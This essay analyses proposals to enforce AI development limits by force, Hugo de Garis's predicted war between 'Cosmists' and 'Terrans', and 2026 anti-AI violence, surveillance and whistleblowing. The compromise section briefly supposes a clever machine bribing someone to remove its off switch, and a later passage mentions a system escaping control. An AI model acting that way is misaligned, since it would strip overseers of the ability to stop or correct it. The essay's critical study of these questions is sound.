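In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *Time* magazine. He wanted every country to shut down its largest AI computing centers and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The limit would fall as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large center anyway, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thought they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such a violation.

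Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* interpreted Yudkowsky as asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war his own plan might cause. The headline is right that he considers superintelligence worse than nuclear war, because he expects superintelligence to leave no survivors, while a nuclear war probably would leave some. But it blurs the difference between accepting some risk of nuclear war and wanting one.

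Sympathetic readers also disagreed when *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One supported the policy as a treaty "with teeth" and warned that it did not justify other extreme acts. Another replied that the proposal went well beyond such a treaty because it would allow attacks on countries that had never signed. This objection is strong because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A country training a large AI system has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense.

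In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky concedes that he is invoking force, but he distinguishes it from lawless violence, which he rejects, because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid the force by obeying it. Most people accept that distinction within a country. Someone can support a law against drunk driving, and accept that police may drag a driver out of a car to enforce it, without being called an advocate of violence. The distinction is harder to apply between countries, because no police force or court stands above both sides and the people killed in a strike on a data center might be technicians with no say in their government's policy.

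He does call for violence, since airstrikes kill people, but only by states, as a last resort and under a public rule. The proposal doesn't support firebombing by a private person, which nobody could predict or avoid by obeying a law.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a full draft treaty, written for the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known systems of 2025 had used. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 advanced AI chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have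 to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also limit research that makes AI more capable.

Most of the draft concerns inspection, because neither government would trust the other's word. A country that refused to join would first face pressure such as sanctions and lose access to chips. The coalition could disrupt a forbidden project only after that, under an article headed "Protective Actions", with airstrikes as the last resort. Scher and colleagues admit that no government has the political will for such an agreement today. They also accept that it would give up America's lead, delay useful technology and create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule.

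A treaty like this would fix one weakness of MAIM. States would agree on the threshold beforehand and inspectors would check compliance, so a government would not have to guess from its spies' reports whether a rival had gone too far. But the threshold would need regular updates, because better methods let developers get more out of the same amount of computing.

A threat to enforce the ban would be most believable against countries that can't hit back. In the worked example's terms, *c* is low for a strike on a small state without nuclear weapons but enormous for one on China or the United States. Yet China and the United States are the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The draft therefore depends on both joining willingly. If one refused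 and the other still tried to enforce the ban, the result could resemble the world war over building superintelligence that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has predicted.

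## The prediction of a world war over building superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent nearly two decades trying to build artificial brains, expects a world war over whether to create superintelligence. He thinks the war will come late this century and kill billions. As early as 1989, in *What If AI Succeeds?*, he called for a world conference on whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. He set out his full argument in *The Artilect War* (2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, and condensed it in a 2008 conference paper with the same title.

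### The argument

"Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is de Garis's word for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He estimates that the brain processes about 10^16 bits a second, since it has 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that carry up to 10 signals a second. A hand-held computer that stored one bit on every atom might process 10^40 bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. De Garis accepts that speed alone isn't intelligence, but he expects brain science to supply what else is needed.

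People then split into three groups. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this almost as a religious duty. Terrans want to forbid them, because an artilect might regard humans as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding computer parts to their brains. De Garis thinks the Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hate Cosmists, since an implant the size of a grain of sugar could do far more thinking than the brain around it.

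In the predicted scenario, household robots get smarter every year, the public grows uneasy, and a violent fringe starts to kill the heads of AI companies. In the 2001 draft, a disaster, such as military robots running out of control, then leads governments to ban further progress. A few hundred Cosmists move secretly to an asteroid, perhaps posing as miners, and develop artilects and a weapon better than anything on Earth. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans instead seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists everywhere.

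The reasoning is the same in both versions. Terrans decide that killing a few million Cosmists is a lesser evil than risking billions of lives. They also think they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would have no chance of winning. The Cosmists follow this debate, expect the attack and arm themselves. The two sides then fight with late-century weapons that kill billions of people, which de Garis calls "gigadeath".

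### How de Garis reaches billions of deaths

De Garis gets his death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph has only four points: the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), World War I (20 million), World War II (50 to 100 million) and his own prediction.

The arithmetic does lead to billions. Taking 70 million for World War II, the toll rose 70-fold in the 133 years between the middle of the Napoleonic Wars and the middle of World War II. At the same rate of growth, a war in 2090, 148 years later, would kill

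70 million × 70^(148/133) ≈ 8 billion

But the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, not one million. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of 1850–1864 that killed at least 20 million.

| Line drawn to World War II from | Predicted deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million deaths (de Garis's figure) | 8 billion |
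| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million deaths | 1.3 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million deaths | 0.6 billion |
| World War I, 20 million deaths | 90 billion, several times the number of people likely to be alive |

The line that reaches 8 billion in 2090 passes 1 billion in about 2025, yet no war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as World War II. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found no reliable upward or downward trend in their size.

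In a shorter essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis starts instead from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century. That figure covers a century of wars, purges and genocides, so we can't tell from it how many people a single war would kill.

A war that kills billions is still possible, and it wouldn't need new weapons. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. The death toll depends much more on whether nuclear powers are fighting than on when the war happens.

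### Why the Terrans might not attack

The Terrans' reasoning is persuasive only if the attack would kill relatively few people. Suppose artilects might kill all eight billion people, and killing five million Cosmists would remove that danger. A leader who cared only about the number of deaths would attack if the chance of extinction was above about 0.06%.

De Garis, though, gives the Terrans roughly an even chance of winning and expects billions to die. Suppose the war killed two billion people and had a 50% chance of preventing extinction. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the war, expected deaths, in billions, would be 8*p* without the war and 2 + 3*p* with it, so the war would save lives only if *p* were above 40%. Terrans who knew that the Cosmists were armed would need to be far more certain of extinction to justify attacking than Terrans who expected to massacre them.

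De Garis expects a new generation of Cosmists to try again a few decades after any defeat, and thinks the wars could repeat until the Cosmists win. A Terran who believed this would be sacrificing billions of people only to delay superintelligence. He also compares the standoff between Earth and the asteroid to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those two countries never fought each other directly.

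### Whether there would be two camps

De Garis expects opinion to split evenly, based on votes he held after his lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40 to 60% did.

People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not typical of the public, and raising a hand does not commit them to anything. De Garis writes that most people are, like him, highly ambivalent. He also predicts that most would side with the Terrans once the danger seemed real, which would leave the Cosmists a small minority. In 2026, many Americans would belong to both camps, because they fear AI but also want their country to develop it faster than China.

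De Garis's best precedent is the conflict over who should own capital, which did divide much of the world into armed blocs. But communists promised land and bread to people who had little of either, while Cosmists, in his sense of the word, offer followers the prospect of being surpassed and perhaps killed. Most real supporters of AI want medicine, money or national strength, and they could get much of that from less powerful systems.

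### Who would have the armies

Neither camp starts with an army, and de Garis gives different accounts of how they would get one. In the 2008 paper, he expects defense ministries to favor building artilects, because neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. The Cosmists would then have most of the world's weapons, and a Terran attack would look hopeless. In the 2001 draft, nearly every government turns Terran, so the Cosmists have only what a few hundred colonists can invent and would need a miraculous weapon to make the fight even.

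It also matters whether the split falls between countries or inside them. De Garis briefly considers a split between countries, in which Japan refuses to join a ban because its economy depends on robots, and other countries respond with an embargo. He expects such holdouts to give in eventually. A war between the United States and China over AI would be different, because both governments want to build it. In de Garis's terms, two Cosmist powers would be fighting over who builds it first. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, similarly predicts that any new world war would be about religion, money and national pride, though it calls the dilemma over AI real.

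His idea of a war over beliefs about building AI is most plausible as a conflict inside countries, but a death toll in the billions is most plausible in a war between them. No civil war, not even the Taiping Rebellion, has killed anything close to a billion people. One could do so only if the two sides divided up a nuclear arsenal or other nuclear powers joined in.

### Whether compromise is impossible

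De Garis sees building artilects as a yes-or-no choice, and he thinks the Terrans would accept only zero risk. He doubts anyone could reassure them. He expects engineers to evolve artilects by trial and error, much as he evolved his own circuits, so nobody would understand the results well enough to predict their behavior. A rule against harming people might disappear in the next round of changes, and a clever machine could bribe someone to remove its off switch.

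These difficulties are serious, but they don't rule out a bargain. Governments could allow AI up to some level and forbid it beyond that, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. De Garis himself proposed something similar. He wanted research to continue for another 30 or 40 years, because useful robots would do most of the boring and dangerous work, and he wanted humanity to decide after that whether to go further.

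He considers eight ways to avoid catastrophe and rejects them all. In one, the Terrans win quickly with little loss. In others, Cosmism dies out, everyone becomes a Cyborg, or the artilects leave. Four begin with the Cosmists escaping into deep space. None involves a negotiated limit that both sides keep, which is the most obvious alternative to war.

In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to an online discussion list, Finney (1997) mentions that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected separation to bring temporary stability, with the AIs in space leaving the Earth alone. De Garis answers that the artilects could always come back, so the Terrans would hunt down the colony however far it went.

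The war would also take time to develop. De Garis accepts that if machines went from their first signs of real intelligence to explosive growth in less than about five years, people would have no time to form hostile camps, and the machines would decide the outcome. In 2001 he expected this transition to take decades. Many people who fear extinction now expect superintelligence within a few years. By his reasoning, so short a timeline would make a war among humans less likely without making the machines any safer.

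### The prediction and the politics of 2026

De Garis correctly predicted some of the early steps, including a rivalry between the United States and China, growing public unease, and attacks on AI companies and their leaders. The alleged attempt to kill Sam Altman and the broken windows in Montreal fit the last of these. But he expected such attacks when the public was close to panic, as a stage on the way to war. In 2026 the main groups that campaign about the risk of extinction from AI condemned the attack on Altman's home, and no campaign of violence has followed it.

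The political division he expected has not appeared either. Opposition to data centers is strong among both Democrats and Republicans. Most opponents want rules, pauses or a different site, and even those who want a complete ban are usually trying to stop data centers rather than AI itself.

Many builders share the Terrans' fear, as the 2023 warning about extinction showed. This makes a bargain easier, because people on both sides want to avoid the same disaster. It could also make opponents angrier at builders who believe in the danger but keep building.

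### A religious apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same features in popular books by AI and robotics researchers.

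De Garis's work has all three. He calls human life puny, imagines immortal minds exploring the universe, and describes Cyborgs who turn themselves into gods. He also calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion," so Geraci's religious reading partly follows de Garis's own description. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council builds on Geraci's work and adds that such stories treat upheaval as a necessary step toward paradise. That describes de Garis's more fanatical Cosmists well, but it fits de Garis himself less well, because he says the war he predicts keeps him awake at night and asks readers to suggest a way out.

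Geraci's reading helps explain why de Garis sees two irreconcilable sides and a final battle where a political scientist might see interest groups and a budget dispute. But it can't disprove the prediction, since a warning about nuclear war can also sound like the Book of Revelation. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci objects more directly that prophetic books have rarely led to apocalypses. He also doubts that we can learn much about godlike machines from one that can answer emails, but AI in 2026 can do far more than that.

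### How de Garis defends himself

Other critics have been blunter. According to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm called such scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories," and the engineer Kevin Warwick compared them to the *Terminator* films. Warwick's comparison misses the point, because those films show people fighting machines, while de Garis predicts that people will fight one another to prevent a war with machines, which he thinks humans would certainly lose.

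He replies that such critics underestimate fear. Most people, he argues, would rather fight Cosmists, who are at least human, than trust a superior species to be kind. He admits that the asteroid colony is speculation, but says the details hardly matter because so many other scenarios end the same way. This defense is weak because those scenarios share the same problematic assumptions, including that both sides are well armed and that no bargain is possible.

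Readers also called de Garis a hypocrite for building artificial brains while warning about them. He answers that he is a Cosmist at heart, but that the public has a right to know in time to stop people like him. He concedes that raising the alarm might bring the war sooner, but thinks humanity would be more likely to survive the war than an attack by artilects. He had another reason to want publicity, as a founding member of Artilect Productions, a small film company that hoped to make a frightening movie about the idea.

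De Garis was still torn between the two camps in a 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, summarized in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*. He was impressed by current AI systems and doubted that humans could keep control of machines that improve themselves.

### Each side's fear of the other

The most useful part of the prediction is its account of the two sides' fear of each other, which doesn't depend on asteroids or the graph. The Terrans strike because they fear what the Cosmists will build, and the Cosmists arm because they expect that attack. De Garis treats the Cosmists' weapons mainly as a deterrent and a means of hitting back, but they could also give the Terrans a second reason to strike by making them fear being attacked first. The war could then happen even if both sides were wrong about AI.

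In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this fear of being attacked first with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Suppose each side in a dispute over AI gives peace a score of 10, striking first a 6 and being struck first a 0. Each will strike only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40%. Both sides prefer peace, but a few threats or a misread military exercise could push their estimates past that point.

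The Terrans' original motive is the same as in a preventive war. Schelling's problem is different because it can arise even when neither side is gaining on the other, but it requires two sides that can seriously hurt each other. Opponents of AI have no army for the companies to fear, so for now the problem applies mainly to governments, and to soldiers who suspect their own commanders of planning a coup.

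## What raises and what lowers the danger

Most people who fear AI don't want to hurt anyone and lack the means for large-scale violence. Police, companies and campaigners still have to decide how to treat these people. They disagree about whether frightening warnings make violence more likely, and whether surveillance of people who repeat those warnings does.

### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

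Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that apocalyptic talk about AI makes people more willing to take risks and accept extreme action. She meant talk by executives as well as campaigners, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both said in public that AI could do terrible harm.

Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone over it, so the poll is poor support for her argument. But many of them presumably expect God to end the world, in which case there is no person they could stop to prevent it.

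In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about a one-sentence public warning on AI risk issued that May. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The first known attack that prosecutors connect with this fear came almost three years later. If warnings strongly increased violence, attacks should have come sooner, but figures like these would not reveal a weak effect on a few unstable people.

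No published study seems to have tested whether hearing such a warning makes people more willing to use violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, quotes research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. The fear may cause the support, or something else, such as distrust of everyone in power, may cause both.

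In a related 2014 experiment, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe had people read political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors did raise support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This somewhat supports Mowshowitz's objection to calling AI developers murderers.

People who believe AI is dangerous reply that silence would be worse. Voters can't demand a law against something they have never heard of. Frightened people would find the arguments anyway, and might conclude from the experts' silence that everyone in authority was hiding the truth.

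A rough calculation shows why believers think warning people about AI is worth the risk of violence. Suppose their warnings caused ten extra deaths a year for a decade, far more than have been recorded so far. If the same warnings lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, they would save 8,000 lives on average. But they would do this only if they led to something useful, such as a treaty. If they convinced only one of two rival governments, they could make war more likely and add to the deaths from violence.

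Abrams accepts part of the reply, because she thinks AI leaders must be open about the risks and wants them to stick to facts. Giving frightened people something to do probably also helps. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found that they worked better when they included advice on how to avoid the danger. A warning about AI could likewise end with a bill to support or a meeting to attend.

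### Talk of an inevitable upheaval

At a Washington event that The National covered, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage criticized "AI evangelism", in which executives say AI will change everything and present it as unstoppable. He thinks this talk creates desperation in people already vulnerable to extremism.

His claim fits one of the six conditions, because people who think the upheaval is inevitable will see no lawful way to stop it. But violence should look just as useless to them, so talk of inevitability seems more likely to produce resignation, or occasionally revenge, than a campaign to stop AI.

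The closest experiments suggest that gloomy forecasts make people withdraw from politics, as the unemployed villagers of Marienthal did. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* combines an analysis of answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries with experiments on about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. In the experiments, some participants saw AI presented as replacing human work and others as creating it. According to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the belief that AI destroys jobs made people less satisfied with democracy and less involved in debates about technology. The experiments tested beliefs about jobs, not the effect of executives' speeches, and they didn't measure support for violence.

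The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reported in July 2026 that industry leaders who used to issue dire warnings about jobs now talk more about AI's benefits, and that some avoid the subject of AI entirely. Dario Amodei denies that such warnings are the main cause of AI's bad reputation. In a post quoted by the reporter Daniel Boguslaw, he called the problem "a crisis of trust", because people suspect companies and governments of looking for new ways to cheat them. If he is right, cheerful forecasts won't help much, especially from companies that were predicting mass unemployment a year earlier. And if the original warnings were right, dropping them would leave workers less time to prepare.

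### Police reports on "anti-tech extremism"

American police agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a security threat. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. Fusion centers are about 80 offices, set up after September 11, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence.

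In one report, analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predict that AI could cause a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years. They think large protests might turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public guide to extremism from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The New York analysts also expect "paranoid views regarding AI" to spread after the trial of the Zizians. WIRED points out that many AI researchers and companies hold a milder version of these views.

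Several fusion centers have also tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes, which is a reasonable standard but doesn't cover a resident who speaks at a budget meeting.

The political background makes the new label more worrying. A presidential memorandum had already directed federal agencies to investigate political violence, focusing on groups whose views it describes as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism." An administration that strongly favors AI could easily treat opponents of AI companies as anti-capitalist.

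Private firms sell similar reports, and they have a reason to make the threat look large because they sell protection against it. Boguslaw (2026), in *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics*, found that one of these firms, RANE, had offered the federal energy regulator an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment." In a webinar, RANE's analysts discussed protests by artists, labor unions and laid-off workers alongside violent extremism.

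### Real threats and useful warnings

The companies have reason to be afraid. According to The Wall Street Journal, San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. One man allegedly threatened to mutilate the children of Anthropic's staff because he thought the company had stolen his work. He said he had no desire to hurt anyone, and police didn't arrest him. In June an Oklahoma man who couldn't reach a human about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol. His complaint is an everyday example of an accountability gap and had nothing to do with extinction.

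The security firm Liferaft counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centers in May as in late February. The number fell somewhat in June. Liferaft sells this kind of monitoring. Its July report also covered posts expressing "opposition to new data centers", so the count depends heavily on how the firm separates threats from complaints.

Warnings sometimes come before any violence. On April 15, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man came into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed." No attack on an Anthropic executive has been publicly reported. Stop AI's warning about Sam Kirchner gave OpenAI time to lock its doors. No one can show that either warning prevented an attack, but a company that ignored such warnings would be reckless.

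The FBI also says that it stopped the plot against the White House fight in June. There is still little evidence linking the plot to AI. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports an allegation that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose many complaints included data centers' water use. Good police work could prevent such an attack whatever its motive.

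Anthropic keeps a list of "persons of interest", which it told the Journal helps it notice early when someone's behavior is getting worse. Several people it reported to the police were already on the list. Its security staff also follow protests. In one case, Boguslaw writes, they learned an hour ahead that a demonstration had moved to an earlier time, and kept an executive away. This did the protesters no obvious harm, but the same information could be used to keep files on them.

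A case in San Francisco shows how hard it can be to judge whether a threat is serious. Anthropic told police that a man had written to its AI model, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy, so they had no way to assess the report. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Common Dreams that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people the police should leave alone.

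### When critics become suspects

In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage expects that treating critics of AI as a security problem would speed up radicalization by persuading some of them that lawful politics is closed to them. According to AlterNet, Lubrano told reporters that the authorities could still avoid the mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism, but that "we're not off to a great start."

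Survey evidence gives this argument some support. In the weeks around the 2024 presidential election, Monique Turner and colleagues asked 1,713 American adults how angry they felt, whether officials cared about people like them, and whether violence was an acceptable way to disagree with the government. Among people who felt ignored, the angriest were the most supportive of violence, but extreme anger did not go with more support among people who thought officials listened (Dolan, 2026, *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*). Support for violence was very low overall, and a survey taken at one time can't show that feeling ignored was the cause.

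In a survey in four European countries, people who felt that their group was shut out of society were more likely to support political violence, but some feelings about politics strengthened this link and others weakened it (Hedrih 2026, *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*). Research on American populists found that distrust of institutions did not explain their support for violence. Fear of social change and a preference for leaders with unchecked power seemed to matter more (Dolan 2023, *Fear of social change and political illiberalism mediate populism's link*). Making institutions more responsive would therefore calm some angry people but have little effect on others.

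Feeling ignored is also different from being watched. Northern Ireland offers more direct evidence on the effect of harsh policing. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence there between 1969 and 1992, including imprisonment without trial. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, clearly reduced the risk of new attacks, and overall they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. Sending an analyst to a town hall is much milder, so the backlash should be smaller too. Most people the police watch never find out, unless somebody leaks the files, as happened with WIRED's documents.

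Monitoring people's opinions is also an inefficient way to find attackers. Suppose ten of the roughly five million Americans most worried about AI would attack someone, and software could flag all ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. Police would have to investigate about 50,000 harmless people to find the ten. A report that a particular man has bought a gun and named a victim is far more useful. Abrams therefore wants police to concentrate on signs of violent intent while politicians deal with the complaints.

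### How open the lawful routes are

Elections, laws and courts can reduce anger by giving people something to win, or at least a date when they can try again. How well this works in late 2026 depends on what a person fears.

Opponents of a nearby data center have the best prospects, as November's local votes showed. By June, fourteen states were also considering pauses in data center construction. Some technology executives regard such measures as concessions to extremists, but Veilleux-Lepage disagrees. He told the Washington event that New York's pause narrows the accountability gap, because the state will study the effects on water and the environment and publish the findings. Most restrictions so far have followed public meetings and votes. The executives would have a better argument if a legislature changed the law just after an attack and seemed to be responding to it.

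National politics looks less open. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to curb state regulation of AI. Abrams reports that some of the largest technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months and have nearly doubled such spending since 2020. She also cites surveys in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. But the federal government has been somewhat responsive. In May Trump backed out of an order to create a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the most capable models, but in June he signed a similar one. A bipartisan bill on AI regulation is also before the House.

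American courts generally require a concrete injury. Parents can sue over a chatbot and neighbors over a zoning decision, but nobody can expect to win a case about an extinction that may happen in ten years. People who fear extinction therefore depend almost entirely on legislatures and treaties, which are the slowest routes, even though they believe they have the least time.

Americans' support for political violence had fallen by mid-2026, according to a study listed in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the decline extended across the political spectrum. Opposition to nearby data centers rose steeply over roughly the same period. Anger about one use of AI can evidently grow while general approval of violence falls, perhaps because people expect their anger to affect elections.

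### Insiders who think their employer endangers everyone

Veilleux-Lepage knows of no AI researcher or developer who has committed or planned political violence. He still worries about a person who comes to believe that they helped build something catastrophic and that nobody in charge will stop it.

The nearest precedents are Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets. Veilleux-Lepage gives two reasons why an AI insider might do something more drastic than leaking. Leakers expect the public to correct the problem after learning about it, but someone who expects superintelligence within months may think there is no time for that. Snowden and Manning also revealed things that had already happened, which are easier to prove than a future disaster.

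But an insider has better lawful options than almost anyone else who fears AI. An insider with evidence that a system was escaping control could persuade a government to act against every company at once, which an attack on one employer could not do. Insiders also know how many colleagues could continue their work. Several senior researchers have resigned and spoken publicly, as Alex Turner did in June 2026.

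Companies have sometimes made it harder for employees to warn the public about AI risks. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it or risk losing valuable shares, a practice it then dropped. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

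California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced AI from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming may have less protection. Nobody has tested whether such laws prevent violence. An employee who uses the official channel and hears nothing back could become bitter, so the people who receive the reports have to answer them.

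### What movements can do about their own members

A movement can make violence less likely by refusing to approve of it and by noticing when a member is in trouble, since members hear things that the police don't. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in 64% of cases, the attacker had told friends or relatives of an intention to act. This suggests that a friend who speaks up could prevent some attacks, though the study covers only people who became terrorists, so it doesn't show how many others said similar things and never acted.

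Rules against violence make it easier for friends to report a threat, because the rules make clear in advance that reporting is not a betrayal. But they may also lead people who find a group too cautious to take their frustration to another. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI had organized a protest with the person who Stop AI later said had made threats. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. A promise not to cooperate protects a group's reputation, but someone still needs to warn the new group when a worrying person moves to it.

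Prevention works worst at the edge of a movement, where nobody sees much of what a person says or does. Before the attack on Altman's home, Daniel Moreno-Gama told the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. The interviewers had no obvious reason to report him for an opinion that many AI researchers share, and PauseAI's moderators knew him only from its chat server. Other people never join a campaign group, so no group can expel them. Lubrano said at the Washington event that young people who know little about Ted Kaczynski's crimes routinely share quotations from him online.

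Relatives may be the only people who see enough to know that help is needed, but cases like the police shooting in Florida give them good reason to hesitate to call the police. A family is more likely to ask for help early if it can reach someone other than an armed officer. In parts of the United States, the 988 crisis line can send a team of counselors.
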